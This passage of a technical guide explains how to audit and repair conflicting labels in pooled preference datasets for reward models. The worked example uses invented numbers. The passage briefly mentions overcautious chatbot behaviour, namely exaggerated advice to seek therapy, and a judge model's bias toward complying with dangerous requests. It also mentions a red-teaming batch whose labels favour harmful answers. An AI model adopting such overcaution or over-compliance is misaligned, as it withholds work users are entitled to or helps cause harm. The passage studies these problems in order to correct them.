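Authority is the hardest role to justify. Coyne argues that annotators can hold it only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to accept their decision. Few preference datasets meet the first condition, because visitors to a voting website are self-selected and vendors usually hire people for skill or price. Coyne also warns against mixing this role with the extension model. A developer who dismisses annotators for disagreeing with the staff can't then present the remaining labels as the public's choice.

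Pooling datasets mixes annotators in different roles by default. If one source selected annotators who agree with its developers and another asked the public for opinions, a majority vote across the two has no clear meaning. Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate questions, because judging a medication dose may require a different annotator role than judging tone.

### Removing, modeling or preserving the disagreement

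A developer can remove labels that conflict with the target, train a model to predict the disagreement, or keep every label and build a chatbot that reflects the different views.

Removing conflicting labels suits a reward model that gives each response one score, since such a model can't satisfy two opposite conventions. But developers often take the majority's labels as the standard, and Basile and colleagues object that this turns a majority's opinion into seemingly objective advice. Chakraborty and colleagues' simulations showed that minorities can lose a lot even when no one removes their labels.

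A defender of removal can reply that prescriptive annotation follows a written rule rather than the majority's labels. The rule can support the minority's label, and anyone who reads it can challenge it. This is a good reply if the rule was written before the developer counted the labels and the people it affects can read it. It doesn't justify keeping the majority label by default. The developer can also limit the damage from removal by leaving the conflicting pairs out of one reward model's training data while keeping them in the archive.

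Modeling the disagreement avoids discarding anyone's view. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. An ordinary reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer, but at only 0.57 when it had several. Training that accounted for simulated disagreement raised the second correlation to 0.63. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) goes further by giving each response a distribution of scores, which can have two peaks if annotators are divided.

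However, the chatbot still has to answer, and a forecast of who will like which answer doesn't settle whom to please. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, show how much the last step matters. They treat annotators as a jury in which each member i assigns a response a value v_i, and combine the values with a welfare function:

W = (average of v_i^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

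The parameter α sets how much extra weight goes to the people who are worst off. When α is 0, W is the ordinary average. When α is 1, the formula needs a limit, and W becomes the geometric mean. As α grows, W approaches the lowest value that anyone assigns. Suppose the 60% who follow convention A value the thorough answer at 8 and the terse one at 5, while the 40% who follow convention B value them at 2 and 6.

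| Choice of α | Thorough answer | Terse answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 (average) | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| 1 (geometric mean) | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Very large (worst-off person) | 2 | 5 |

The winner changes across the three rows even though everyone's values stay the same. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't resolve how to combine conflicting preferences or represent minorities fairly. The best reply is that modeling makes the choice visible and reversible, since a developer can change α without collecting new labels. But the modeling requires values that can be compared between people, which ordinary preference labels don't provide.

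A model can also look fair overall while being wrong about every group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two equally large groups, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still correctly predicts 50% overall. A developer who models disagreement should therefore state whose preferences the model is supposed to match and check each group separately.

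Preserving disagreement means carrying it through to the chatbot's answers. Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways to do this, each with its own difficulty:

- A chatbot with Overton pluralism presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable. Someone has to set the limits of that range, and if they set them badly, the chatbot may treat a fringe claim as equal to a well-supported one.
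- A chatbot with steerable pluralism adopts a perspective that someone specifies. The developer has to decide which perspectives to allow, and broad ones, such as a nationality, invite stereotypes.
- A chatbot with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. It therefore repeats harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, unless the developer excludes them.

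Current training seems to push the other way. Sorensen and colleagues compared language models' survey answers with those of people in the United States, before and after developers trained the models to be assistants. The distance between the two sets of answers grew in every model family they tested. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, it rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where 0 means identical. The comparison covers all of the assistant training, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from reward models or pooled labels. Developers can also train for pluralism, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for teaching a single small model to present several views.

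A developer who preserves every label also keeps careless clicks and preferences for harmful answers. A review like the one in VariErr can remove many careless labels, but it won't remove harmful preferences, because people may sincerely defend them. Ghafouri and colleagues propose first applying an objective minimum standard, which would rule out many preferences people hold, and allowing pluralism only for legitimate tradeoffs above it. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) also argues that systems shouldn't display or act on every expressed preference. It criticizes existing kinds of pluralism for not adequately addressing how values depend on social roles, power and institutions.

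These limits are reasonable, but accepting them means accepting part of the argument for removal, because a developer who sets a minimum standard has to remove some sincere labels. The developer therefore has to choose among the three options separately for each kind of conflict.

### Short answers and long ones

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets that *Diverging Preferences* examined. Usually no fact makes a short answer better than a long one, and Coyne argues that developers may settle questions of style because they own the product and its reputation is at stake. A developer who wants brevity can therefore remove the vendor's labels that favor long answers from the training set without claiming that the annotators were wrong.

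Removing one convention's labels discards useful data if users' tastes vary. A chatbot that lets people choose between brief and detailed answers needs to learn both conventions, so the developer should keep both sets of labels and record which convention each follows. This is a harmless form of steerable pluralism, because users can state their preference instead of having it guessed from their demographic group.

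The painkiller example is harder because the long answer also contains medical information. Whether kidney disease makes ibuprofen dangerous is a question of fact and doesn't depend on a preference for brevity. Before removing the vendor's labels, the auditor should separate pairs where the extra words are padding from pairs where they include a medical warning. A medical expert, not a majority of annotators, should judge the second group. If the expert finds that some users need the warning, the target standard is wrong and the developer should change it.

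### Refusing a dangerous request

Suppose a user asks for help planning a bank robbery, and the pool contains labels that favor a detailed plan over a refusal. Some may come from HH-RLHF's red-teaming task, which asked workers to choose the more harmful response, and these only need the chosen and rejected responses swapped. Others may come from LMArena, whose voters tend to reject refusals. A perspectivist might want to keep these votes because they are honest opinions.

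Users' votes are poor grounds for training a chatbot to help with robberies, because the victims have no vote. Even a perfectly representative sample of users would leave out the victims, who have a strong interest in the result. Coyne notes that developers remain fully accountable when annotators merely extend the developers' judgment, and that spreading the decision among annotators can leave no one responsible for the harm. The developer should write the rule, remove the labels that break it, and take responsibility for the consequences.

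One MultiPref user asked for concepts for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response refused and the other welcomed the question, and annotators disagreed. A general rule against dangerous requests doesn't settle whether fiction like this is acceptable. Röttger and colleagues' experiment suggests that annotators will apply their own views until the guidelines cover such examples in detail. The developer can add a rule about fiction and relabel the affected pairs, or leave them out until it has one.

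Using a language model to break the tie would be a mistake. When *Diverging Preferences* tested a judge on divided pairs of this kind, the response that complied won 68% of the time and lost 18%. A developer who relied on that judge would be adopting a preference for compliance without discussing it.

Developers can also treat many disagreements about refusals as differences of style. In a fifth of MultiPref's divided pairs, both responses refused and annotators disagreed about which way of refusing was better. The judge chose refusals that encouraged professional help in 77% of comparisons. A reward model trained on its judgments could bring back the exaggerated advice to seek therapy that Bai and colleagues saw in early chatbots.

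### A disputed political question

Wu and Bodhwani use the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. If one response argues for expansion, the other argues for keeping access as it is, and 58% of annotators prefer the first, there may be no errors among the labels.

Removing the minority's labels would train the reward model to score one political position higher. Keeping them may not help much, because reinforcement learning can amplify even a slight majority preference until the chatbot almost always gives the more popular answer. Distributional pluralism would give answers in proportion to the labelers' preferences, but it would serve individuals badly because each user would get a one-sided answer chosen more or less at random. Steering would let users ask for the case from a particular viewpoint. This is useful for someone preparing for a debate, but it doesn't settle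 what to tell a user who hasn't specified a viewpoint.

Overton pluralism fits this question best. The developer can set aside labels that merely reward a position and collect new ones by asking annotators to prefer the response that explains the main positions fairly. This rule is also a choice, and some annotators would reject it. PRISM's annotators, for example, tended to reject responses that declined to give opinions on controversial topics. Coyne would give the decision to a representative group of citizens, since reasonable people disagree and the answer affects all of them. A pool of vendor labels and website votes, however large, can't stand in for such a group.

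Some political disputes include questions of fact, which need separate treatment. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election. A representative group could reasonably decide whether the chatbot should discuss the subject, but not who won. If the chatbot does answer, labels that favor the wrong winner are factual errors, even when the annotators sincerely believe them, and presenting both claims as equally reasonable would be false balance.

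## Repairing the pool and checking the result

After deciding which conflicting labels to respect, a developer has to change the training data or the reward model. The options range from deleting a subset to keeping every label and training several models. Each suits a different kind of conflict, and some make the data worse if applied to the wrong kind.

### Dropping a subset

The simplest repair is to delete every pair of the disputed kind. This makes sense when the conflict affects most of an identifiable subset and other sources cover similar prompts. Without that coverage, the reward model has to extrapolate on those prompts.

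Removing data often does less harm than it seems. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) compared reward models on RewardBench. PKU-SafeRLHF gave the best safety scores at every training size, and 10,000 of its pairs outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Working on Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs didn't improve on their starting model. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion.

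### Dropping or down-weighting flagged pairs

If the bad labels don't form a clear subset, a developer can remove only the pairs that a detector flags. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark, PrefCleanBench. Yeh and Li cleaned four datasets with each method, used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on each cleaned dataset, and scored the trained models' answers with a separate reward model. The table shows average scores for the methods that look for wrong labels with reward models or GPT-4o.

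| How the method finds bad labels | What it does | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No cleaning | – | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Most of six reward models disagree | Remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of six reward models disagree | Flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six reward models disagree | Remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
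| All six reward models disagree | Flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Lowest score gaps, averaged over eight models | Remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Lowest score gaps, averaged over eight models | Flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| GPT-4o disagrees | Remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o disagrees | Flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

Removing the pairs that most of the committee opposed gave the best score on all four datasets. It also raised the score in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training algorithm. With four other base models, it helped in 11 of 16 cases, and all five failures were on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. The table omits the remaining methods, which filter prompts by complexity or variety, or responses by how much they depend on the prompt. Across all 13 methods and four datasets, cleaning lowered the score in 30 of 52 cases, so cleaning a dataset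 isn't always better than leaving it as it is.

Yeh and Li suggest that removal works partly because it deletes bad prompts. Many of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee opposed began with a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions without any product data, and no label on such a pair is very informative.

Label quality doesn't easily explain some of the results. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs whose labels all six models disagreed with halved the score, but removing those along with the others whose labels most models disagreed with raised the score by a third. Individual training runs may vary a lot, so small differences in the table mean little. The benchmark also doesn't test for conflicting conventions. A committee vote removes labels that conflict with the committee's standard, which may differ from the developer's.

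A developer can also give suspicious pairs less weight instead of deleting them. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* learns a weight for each training pair from a small target dataset. It trains a reward model, calculates how a slight change in each pair's weight would have changed the model's loss on the target data, adjusts the weights and repeats. The training data were Arena votes, and the target data were 6,796 pairs on science, math and coding. On separate test pairs, the learned weights reduced the loss by 15%, to 0.578. The best method that only selected pairs reached 0.619. The unweighted loss must have been about 0.68, close to the 0.693 from always predicting 50%.

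A second version of the method calculates each pair's weight from its content, so it can weight new pairs without repeating the whole process. This version suits conflicts that depend on the kind of pair. But because the weights can't be negative, it can remove a reversed label's influence but can't flip the label back.

### Flipping labels

If a fraction a of the labels in a group match the target, flipping every label in the group changes that fraction to 1 − a. A source whose workers consistently chose the worse response might go from 5% agreement to 95%. Flipping therefore works well when a source's labels are fully reversed, and it keeps every pair.

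In 10,000 pairs from the earlier vendor that rewards warnings, the labels are only partly reversed. They match the target on 10% of the 1,500 disputed pairs and on 95% of the others.

| Repair | Pairs left | Labels that match the target |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 10,000 | 82% |
| Flip the whole source | 10,000 | 18% |
| Flip the 1,500 disputed pairs | 10,000 | 94% |
| Flip the disputed pairs and 1,500 others by mistake | 10,000 | 81% |
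| Drop the 1,500 disputed pairs | 8,500 | 95% |

Flipping the labels on the right pairs works about as well as dropping those pairs. But if the auditor's description of the conflict covers 3,000 pairs, twice as many as it should, flipping them all is slightly worse than doing nothing. Dropping them would leave 7,000 pairs, 95% of them correctly labeled, so dropping is safer when the auditor isn't sure how many pairs the conflict affects.

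Flipping individually flagged pairs carries the same risk. Flipping the 100 HH-RLHF labels that influence functions ranked as most harmful would have corrected 47 labels and made 38 correct ones wrong. In PrefCleanBench, five detectors had both a removal and a flipping version. Removal scored higher than flipping in 16 of 20 comparisons, and flipping scored higher than no cleaning in only three.

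Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, report a better result. They trained a reward model on all the human labels in a dataset, then flipped every label it contradicted. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained chatbots with DPO on the original and flipped labels and compared each chatbot with a model that had no preference training. Flipping raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. With about 4,000 test prompts per dataset, the standard error of each difference is about one point, so only the HH-RLHF gain is clearly more than chance.

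In the earlier 60/40 pool, this procedure would flip every label for the terse answer, and convention B would disappear from the data.

Liu and colleagues found that flipping can help when the evidence against a label is stronger. They took the pairs that their curation had discarded but whose flipped labels agreed with their human-guided standard, and added them to the curated set with the labels flipped. The average score over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Some of that gain may come from the larger training set, but the result suggests that a detector based on carefully collected human labels can find pairs worth flipping.

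### Relabeling under the target standard

New labels are the best repair when a subset contains useful prompts but no simple rule separates the right labels from the wrong ones. They cost the most per pair, and their quality depends on how the annotators work.

Liu and colleagues compared several ways of curating the same kind of data. Filtering with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had already labeled raised the score by 0.9 points over using them without such examples. A developer who relabels a pool with a language model should therefore include examples from the anchor set in the model's instructions.

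The human annotators also needed help to produce labels that substantially improved the reward model. A model that started at 71.0 reached 71.4 when annotators had only the conversation and the two responses. It reached 72.1 when they also had notes on the task and a guideline for the specific pair, and 74.2 when they followed a full protocol and could use search engines and AI assistants. Annotators labeled a different subset in each test, and the subsets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the smallest gain may be due to chance.

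Xu and colleagues tried to reduce the number of pairs that people must label. In their method, GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels. People then relabel pairs with low or negative score gaps, and the process repeats. On HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% after people had relabeled 6% of the pairs.

The new human labels had little effect on their own. In a version that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, accuracy after five rounds was 87.7% when the researchers repeated each human label four times and left out the most doubtful machine labels. Without these two steps, it was 75.8%, almost the same as with no human labels. A few hundred corrections can easily fail to outweigh thousands of opposing labels, so a developer should also remove or down-weight the old labels on similar pairs.

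### Giving the reward model a criterion

The remaining repairs keep the conflicting labels. A developer can add a source tag to the reward model's input, or a written criterion such as "prefer the answer that mentions relevant risks". The labels then no longer contradict each other, because the two conventions apply to different inputs. When using the reward model, the developer always supplies the target criterion.

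Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, tested whether reward models can use such a criterion. They built RPR, a dataset later used to test the mixture model MiCRo. Each pair of responses comes with two criteria, and the preferred response depends on which one is applied, so no model can do better than chance without a criterion. For an essay on pineapple pizza, one criterion is whether the response gives facts about nutrition and history, and the other is whether it covers the effect on the food industry.

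| Model | No criterion | With criterion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mistral 7B reward model | 51.0% | 86.7% |
| The same model after training on RPR | 51.1% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% |

GPT-4 Turbo generated the RPR dataset, and the researchers designed it so that the correct choice is easy once the criterion is known. On less tidy data, models often ignored the criterion. One test used human votes from Chatbot Arena with a criterion that called for bad examples, so that poor responses should be rated higher. A model that followed this criterion would disagree with most of the votes, but the original Mistral model still agreed with 65% of them. The model trained on RPR agreed with 52%, and GPT-4 Turbo with 39%.

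One criterion can cover a whole subset. With one criterion for each part of RewardBench, the RPR-trained model's accuracy rose from 83.8% to 87.1%. A model can also infer a criterion from labels. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a profile of a simulated user from 32 of that user's choices, which raised accuracy from 53% to 76%. Accuracy with the true profile was 80%.

This repair requires some overlap between sources. If a vendor with a different convention labeled all the medical prompts, the training data never pairs a medical prompt with the target criterion. The model may then apply the vendor's convention to medical prompts whatever criterion the developer supplies. The auditor can check for this by switching the criterion on disputed pairs and counting how often the predicted preference reverses.

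### Predicting a distribution of scores

If no one recorded which convention produced each label, the reward model can predict a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and the training loss for a pair is

Loss = −log Φ( (μ_c − μ_r) / √(s_c² + s_r²) )

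where c and r mark the chosen and rejected responses and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version predicts a probability for each of several fixed scores.

The spread gives a rough measure of hidden conflict in a dataset:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of s²)

A lower r² means more of the variation comes from something the model doesn't receive as input. For the first version, r² was 0.89 on HH-RLHF's helpfulness data, 0.77 on its harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The other version showed the same pattern, with values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

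The developer can then rank responses by a low percentile instead of the mean, which penalizes responses that some annotators would strongly reject. For a normal distribution, the first percentile is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. A harmful answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5 would score −2.5, while a refusal with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would score −0.7. The researchers tested this ranking on the jailbreak prompts from their earlier comparison.

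| Model trained on both parts of HH-RLHF | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with helpfulness labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, ranked by first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, ranked by first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

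Predicting a distribution helped only after the researchers also changed the ranking rule. Ranking by a low percentile suits conflicts in which one side objects to something dangerous. It is less useful for a conflict over length, because an answer that avoids division may not follow the target standard.

Comparisons also can't fully determine the spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. They add two ratings for single responses, which state whether the response passes a low bar and whether it passes a high one. They call these ratings anchors, but they aren't the labeled pairs of an anchor set. If z₁ and z₂ are the normal quantiles of the probabilities of passing bars at t₁ and t₂, then

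s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = t₁ + s × z₁

For example, if the bars are at −1 and 1, a response that passes the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.

In the experiments, the ratings came from a Skywork reward model or a DeepSeek language model. With ratings from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model trained on MultiPref reached 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary reward model, but its accuracy on a benchmark of human preferences was slightly lower, at 58.2% compared with 59.3%. Doubling every value doesn't change the ranking of responses, even when they are ranked by a low percentile, so the gain on RewardBench may come largely from the extra information in the ratings. The ratings also reflect the convention of the model that gave them, so for an audit they should come from people who know the target guideline.

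### Training separate reward models

A developer who wants to preserve both conventions can train a reward model for each. In the earlier comparison on HH-RLHF, each single-purpose model did better at its own task than the combined model did.

Separate models each have less data, and the developer needs a rule for combining their scores or choosing between them. A product with brief and detailed modes can use one model for each mode. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the developer might require a minimum harmlessness score and then rank the remaining answers by helpfulness. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that separate models are possible only if someone recorded the objective behind each label. If nobody did, a mixture model can supply the groups when the data include annotator IDs, but the auditor should first check that the groups are real.

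### Why overall accuracy is a poor alarm

Any of these repairs can fail without much effect on overall accuracy. Shen and colleagues flipped a random 30% of the training labels in four datasets and trained four kinds of reward model on them. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy.

They explain this by the models' confidence. If annotators prefer a response 90% of the time and 30% of labels then flip, the response still wins

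0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%

of comparisons. The model's predicted probability falls from 0.90 to 0.66, but it still picks the same winner, so accuracy doesn't change. Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual results, isn't a reliable alarm either. On UltraFeedback, the calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 after the flips, because the noise made an overconfident model more cautious.

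The share of accuracy that a model keeps also makes the damage look smaller than it is. A model that falls from 70% accuracy to guessing, which is 50%, still keeps 71% of its accuracy. The lowest figure in the experiment, 79% for Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, would mean a fall to about 55% if the model started at 70%.

A systematic conflict is even easier to miss. If a model reverses its choices on 2% of test pairs and stays the same on the rest, overall accuracy can change by at most two points. Test pairs from the same pool contain the same conflict, so a model that learns the wrong convention may score higher. A successful repair can be just as hard to see, as with LMArena's refusal labels, where the large gain was confined to safety questions. The auditor should therefore test the repaired model on each kind of pair, using anchor labels that were not used in the repair.

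Test prompts must also be new. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* reports removing every test pair whose prompt also occurs in another part of the data, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. This removed 2,245 of 24,806 pairs, or 9%.

### Planting a known conflict

No one knows every wrong label in a real pool. Yeh and Li acknowledge that their benchmark can't measure how many bad labels a method finds or how many good ones it flags. An auditor can measure both by adding a conflict on purpose:

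1. Copy a source that mostly follows the target standard.
2. Have a colleague choose a feature, such as bulleted lists, and reverse the labels on pairs where only one response has it. The auditor shouldn't know which feature it is.
3. Run the full search on the altered copy and on the original.
4. Calculate the share of reversed labels that the search flags, and the share of unchanged labels that it flags.
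5. Reverse the same number of labels at random in another copy, and check whether the search can tell the two cases apart.

The original copy is necessary because some of its labels are already wrong, so a flag on an unchanged label may be correct. The last step is useful because methods that handle random errors may fail when errors depend on a pair's content. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) calls learning from such noise an open challenge.

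A good detector can still produce a poor list of individual errors. In the length test by Min and colleagues, 984 of the 15,000 labels were reversed, and influence functions detected them with an AUC of 0.80. If suspicion scores follow normal curves with equal spread, catching 64% of the reversed labels at that AUC means also flagging 20% of the others. Only 18% of the roughly 3,430 flagged labels would then be planted reversals. That list may be enough to show that the errors involve longer answers, but it is a bad basis for flipping labels automatically.

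The auditor should repeat the test with smaller conflicts until the search misses them. If it finds 1,000 reversed pairs but not 100, a clean result on the real pool doesn't rule out a conflict of 100 pairs.

### When the same model cleans and judges

A repair can appear to succeed because the test labels were changed to follow the same convention as the training labels. Suppose a developer flips every label that favors the terse answer in the 60/40 pool and does the same to the held-out labels. The reward model's accuracy on disputed pairs rises from 58% to 100%, although its ranking hasn't changed. If the target standard favors terse answers, the repair has made every disputed label wrong.

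The accuracy figures in RLTHF have a version of this problem. In all their experiments, Xu and colleagues used the flipped labels both as the correct answers and in place of new human annotations. The 89.6% accuracy therefore measures agreement with labels that a reward model had already edited. Their chatbot comparison is more independent, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the answers and GPT models had supplied the first labels. But its instructions asked for concise answers, so the win rates also reflect a convention about length.

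In PrefCleanBench, GPT-4o was one of the cleaners and also judged which chatbot gave better answers. This could favor data cleaned by GPT-4o, although that data didn't rank first. Yeh and Li also scored the answers with a separate reward model and had people check a sample of 50. But a separate reward model may have learned from the same public datasets as the committee, so it may share the committee's convention.

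The safest judges are people who apply the target guideline to new pairs without knowing which version of the model they are testing. If a language model has to judge, it should come from another company, and the auditor should first measure how often it agrees with the anchor set on each kind of pair.

### A worked audit of three sources

Suppose a developer has 100,000 preference pairs for a general chatbot. The target standard favors the shorter of two correct answers, unless the longer one contains a warning the user needs. It also favors refusing dangerous requests. The numbers in this example are invented.

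The auditor starts by listing the sources of the data. The first vendor supplied 40,000 pairs under the target guideline, and the second supplied 35,000 under a guideline that favors responses that mention risks. The other 25,000 are votes from a public website with no instructions. A note in the second vendor's files shows that 3,000 of its pairs come from a red-teaming task in which workers chose the more harmful response. The auditor treats this batch as a separate group.

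Next, people who know the target guideline label a sample from each source without seeing the original labels. With the red-teaming batch excluded, the second vendor's labels match the target on 79% of pairs and the website's on 75%. A breakdown by kind of pair suggests that the website is not the bigger problem, despite its lower match rate.

| Group | Pairs in the pool | Anchor pairs | Match the target |
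|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First vendor | 40,000 | 300 | 91% |
| Second vendor, red-teaming batch | 3,000 | 100 | 6% |
| Second vendor, only one answer has warnings | 5,000 | 200 | 24% |
| Second vendor, other pairs | 27,000 | 200 | 89% |
| Website, one answer refuses a seemingly dangerous request | 1,000 | 100 | 15% |
| Website, other pairs | 24,000 | 200 | 78% |

Agreement in three groups is far below 50%, which random mistakes can't explain. The website's other votes match less often than the vendors' labels do. But when the auditor tests those votes with a reward model trained on the first vendor's data, agreement rises steadily with the score gap. Most of the mismatches are therefore probably on near ties, so the auditor keeps these votes.

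The red-teaming batch is a full reversal, so the auditor flips all 3,000 labels. About 94% should then match the target.

The 5,000 pairs with warnings need more care. Flipping all their labels would raise the match rate from 24% to 76%, but it would also reverse the labels that teach the model to keep necessary warnings. The anchor labels favor the answer with warnings in 44 of the 200 sampled pairs, and the vendor labeled 42 of those correctly. All 44 are among the 60 sampled pairs that concern health, so the auditor divides the pairs by topic. Medical experts relabel the 1,500 health pairs. The vendor matched the target on only 5 of the other 140 sampled pairs, so the auditor flips the remaining 3,500 labels and archives the originals in case the developer later wants a detailed mode.

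The auditor then reads the 15 website votes on refusals that match the target. In most of them, the request only sounded dangerous, and voters rightly preferred the helpful answer. Flipping the group would make these labels wrong. Since the first vendor and the red-teaming batch already provide examples of good refusals, the auditor drops all 1,000 pairs.

To test whether the search could have missed another conflict, a colleague copies the second vendor's other pairs and reverses the labels on 2,000 in which only one response uses a list. The reward model trained on the first vendor's data flagged 8% of these labels before the reversal and flags 62% after it. Its flag rate on the other 25,000 labels stays at 8%. The conflict is obvious when the auditor compares flag rates by feature, but only 38% of all flags in the altered copy fall on reversed labels, so the auditor uses flags to find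 suspicious kinds of pairs, not to flip individual labels. A search through 30 other features in the real data finds no similar excess.

The developer now has 99,000 pairs: 91,000 unchanged, 6,500 flipped and 1,500 relabeled. As a final check, the auditor trains three reward models and tests them on 300 new anchor pairs of each kind. The auditor trains one on the original pool, one on the repaired pool, and one on a pool with the same repairs except that all 5,000 labels on pairs with warnings are flipped. The overall figures weight each kind of pair by how often it is expected to occur in use.

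| Kind of pair | Expected share | Original pool | All warning labels flipped | Repaired pool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unnecessary warnings | 4% | 41% | 86% | 85% |
| Necessary warnings | 1.5% | 88% | 31% | 85% |
| Dangerous requests | 1% | 58% | 93% | 93% |
| Requests that only sound dangerous | 0.5% | 86% | 85% | 85% |
| Everything else | 93% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Overall | 100% | 80.2% | 81.5% | 82.3% |

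Flipping all the warning labels would give higher overall accuracy than the original pool, but it would also teach the reward model to reject most of the warnings that users need. The developer chooses the repaired pool and has the auditor check new anchor pairs whenever a vendor changes its guideline.
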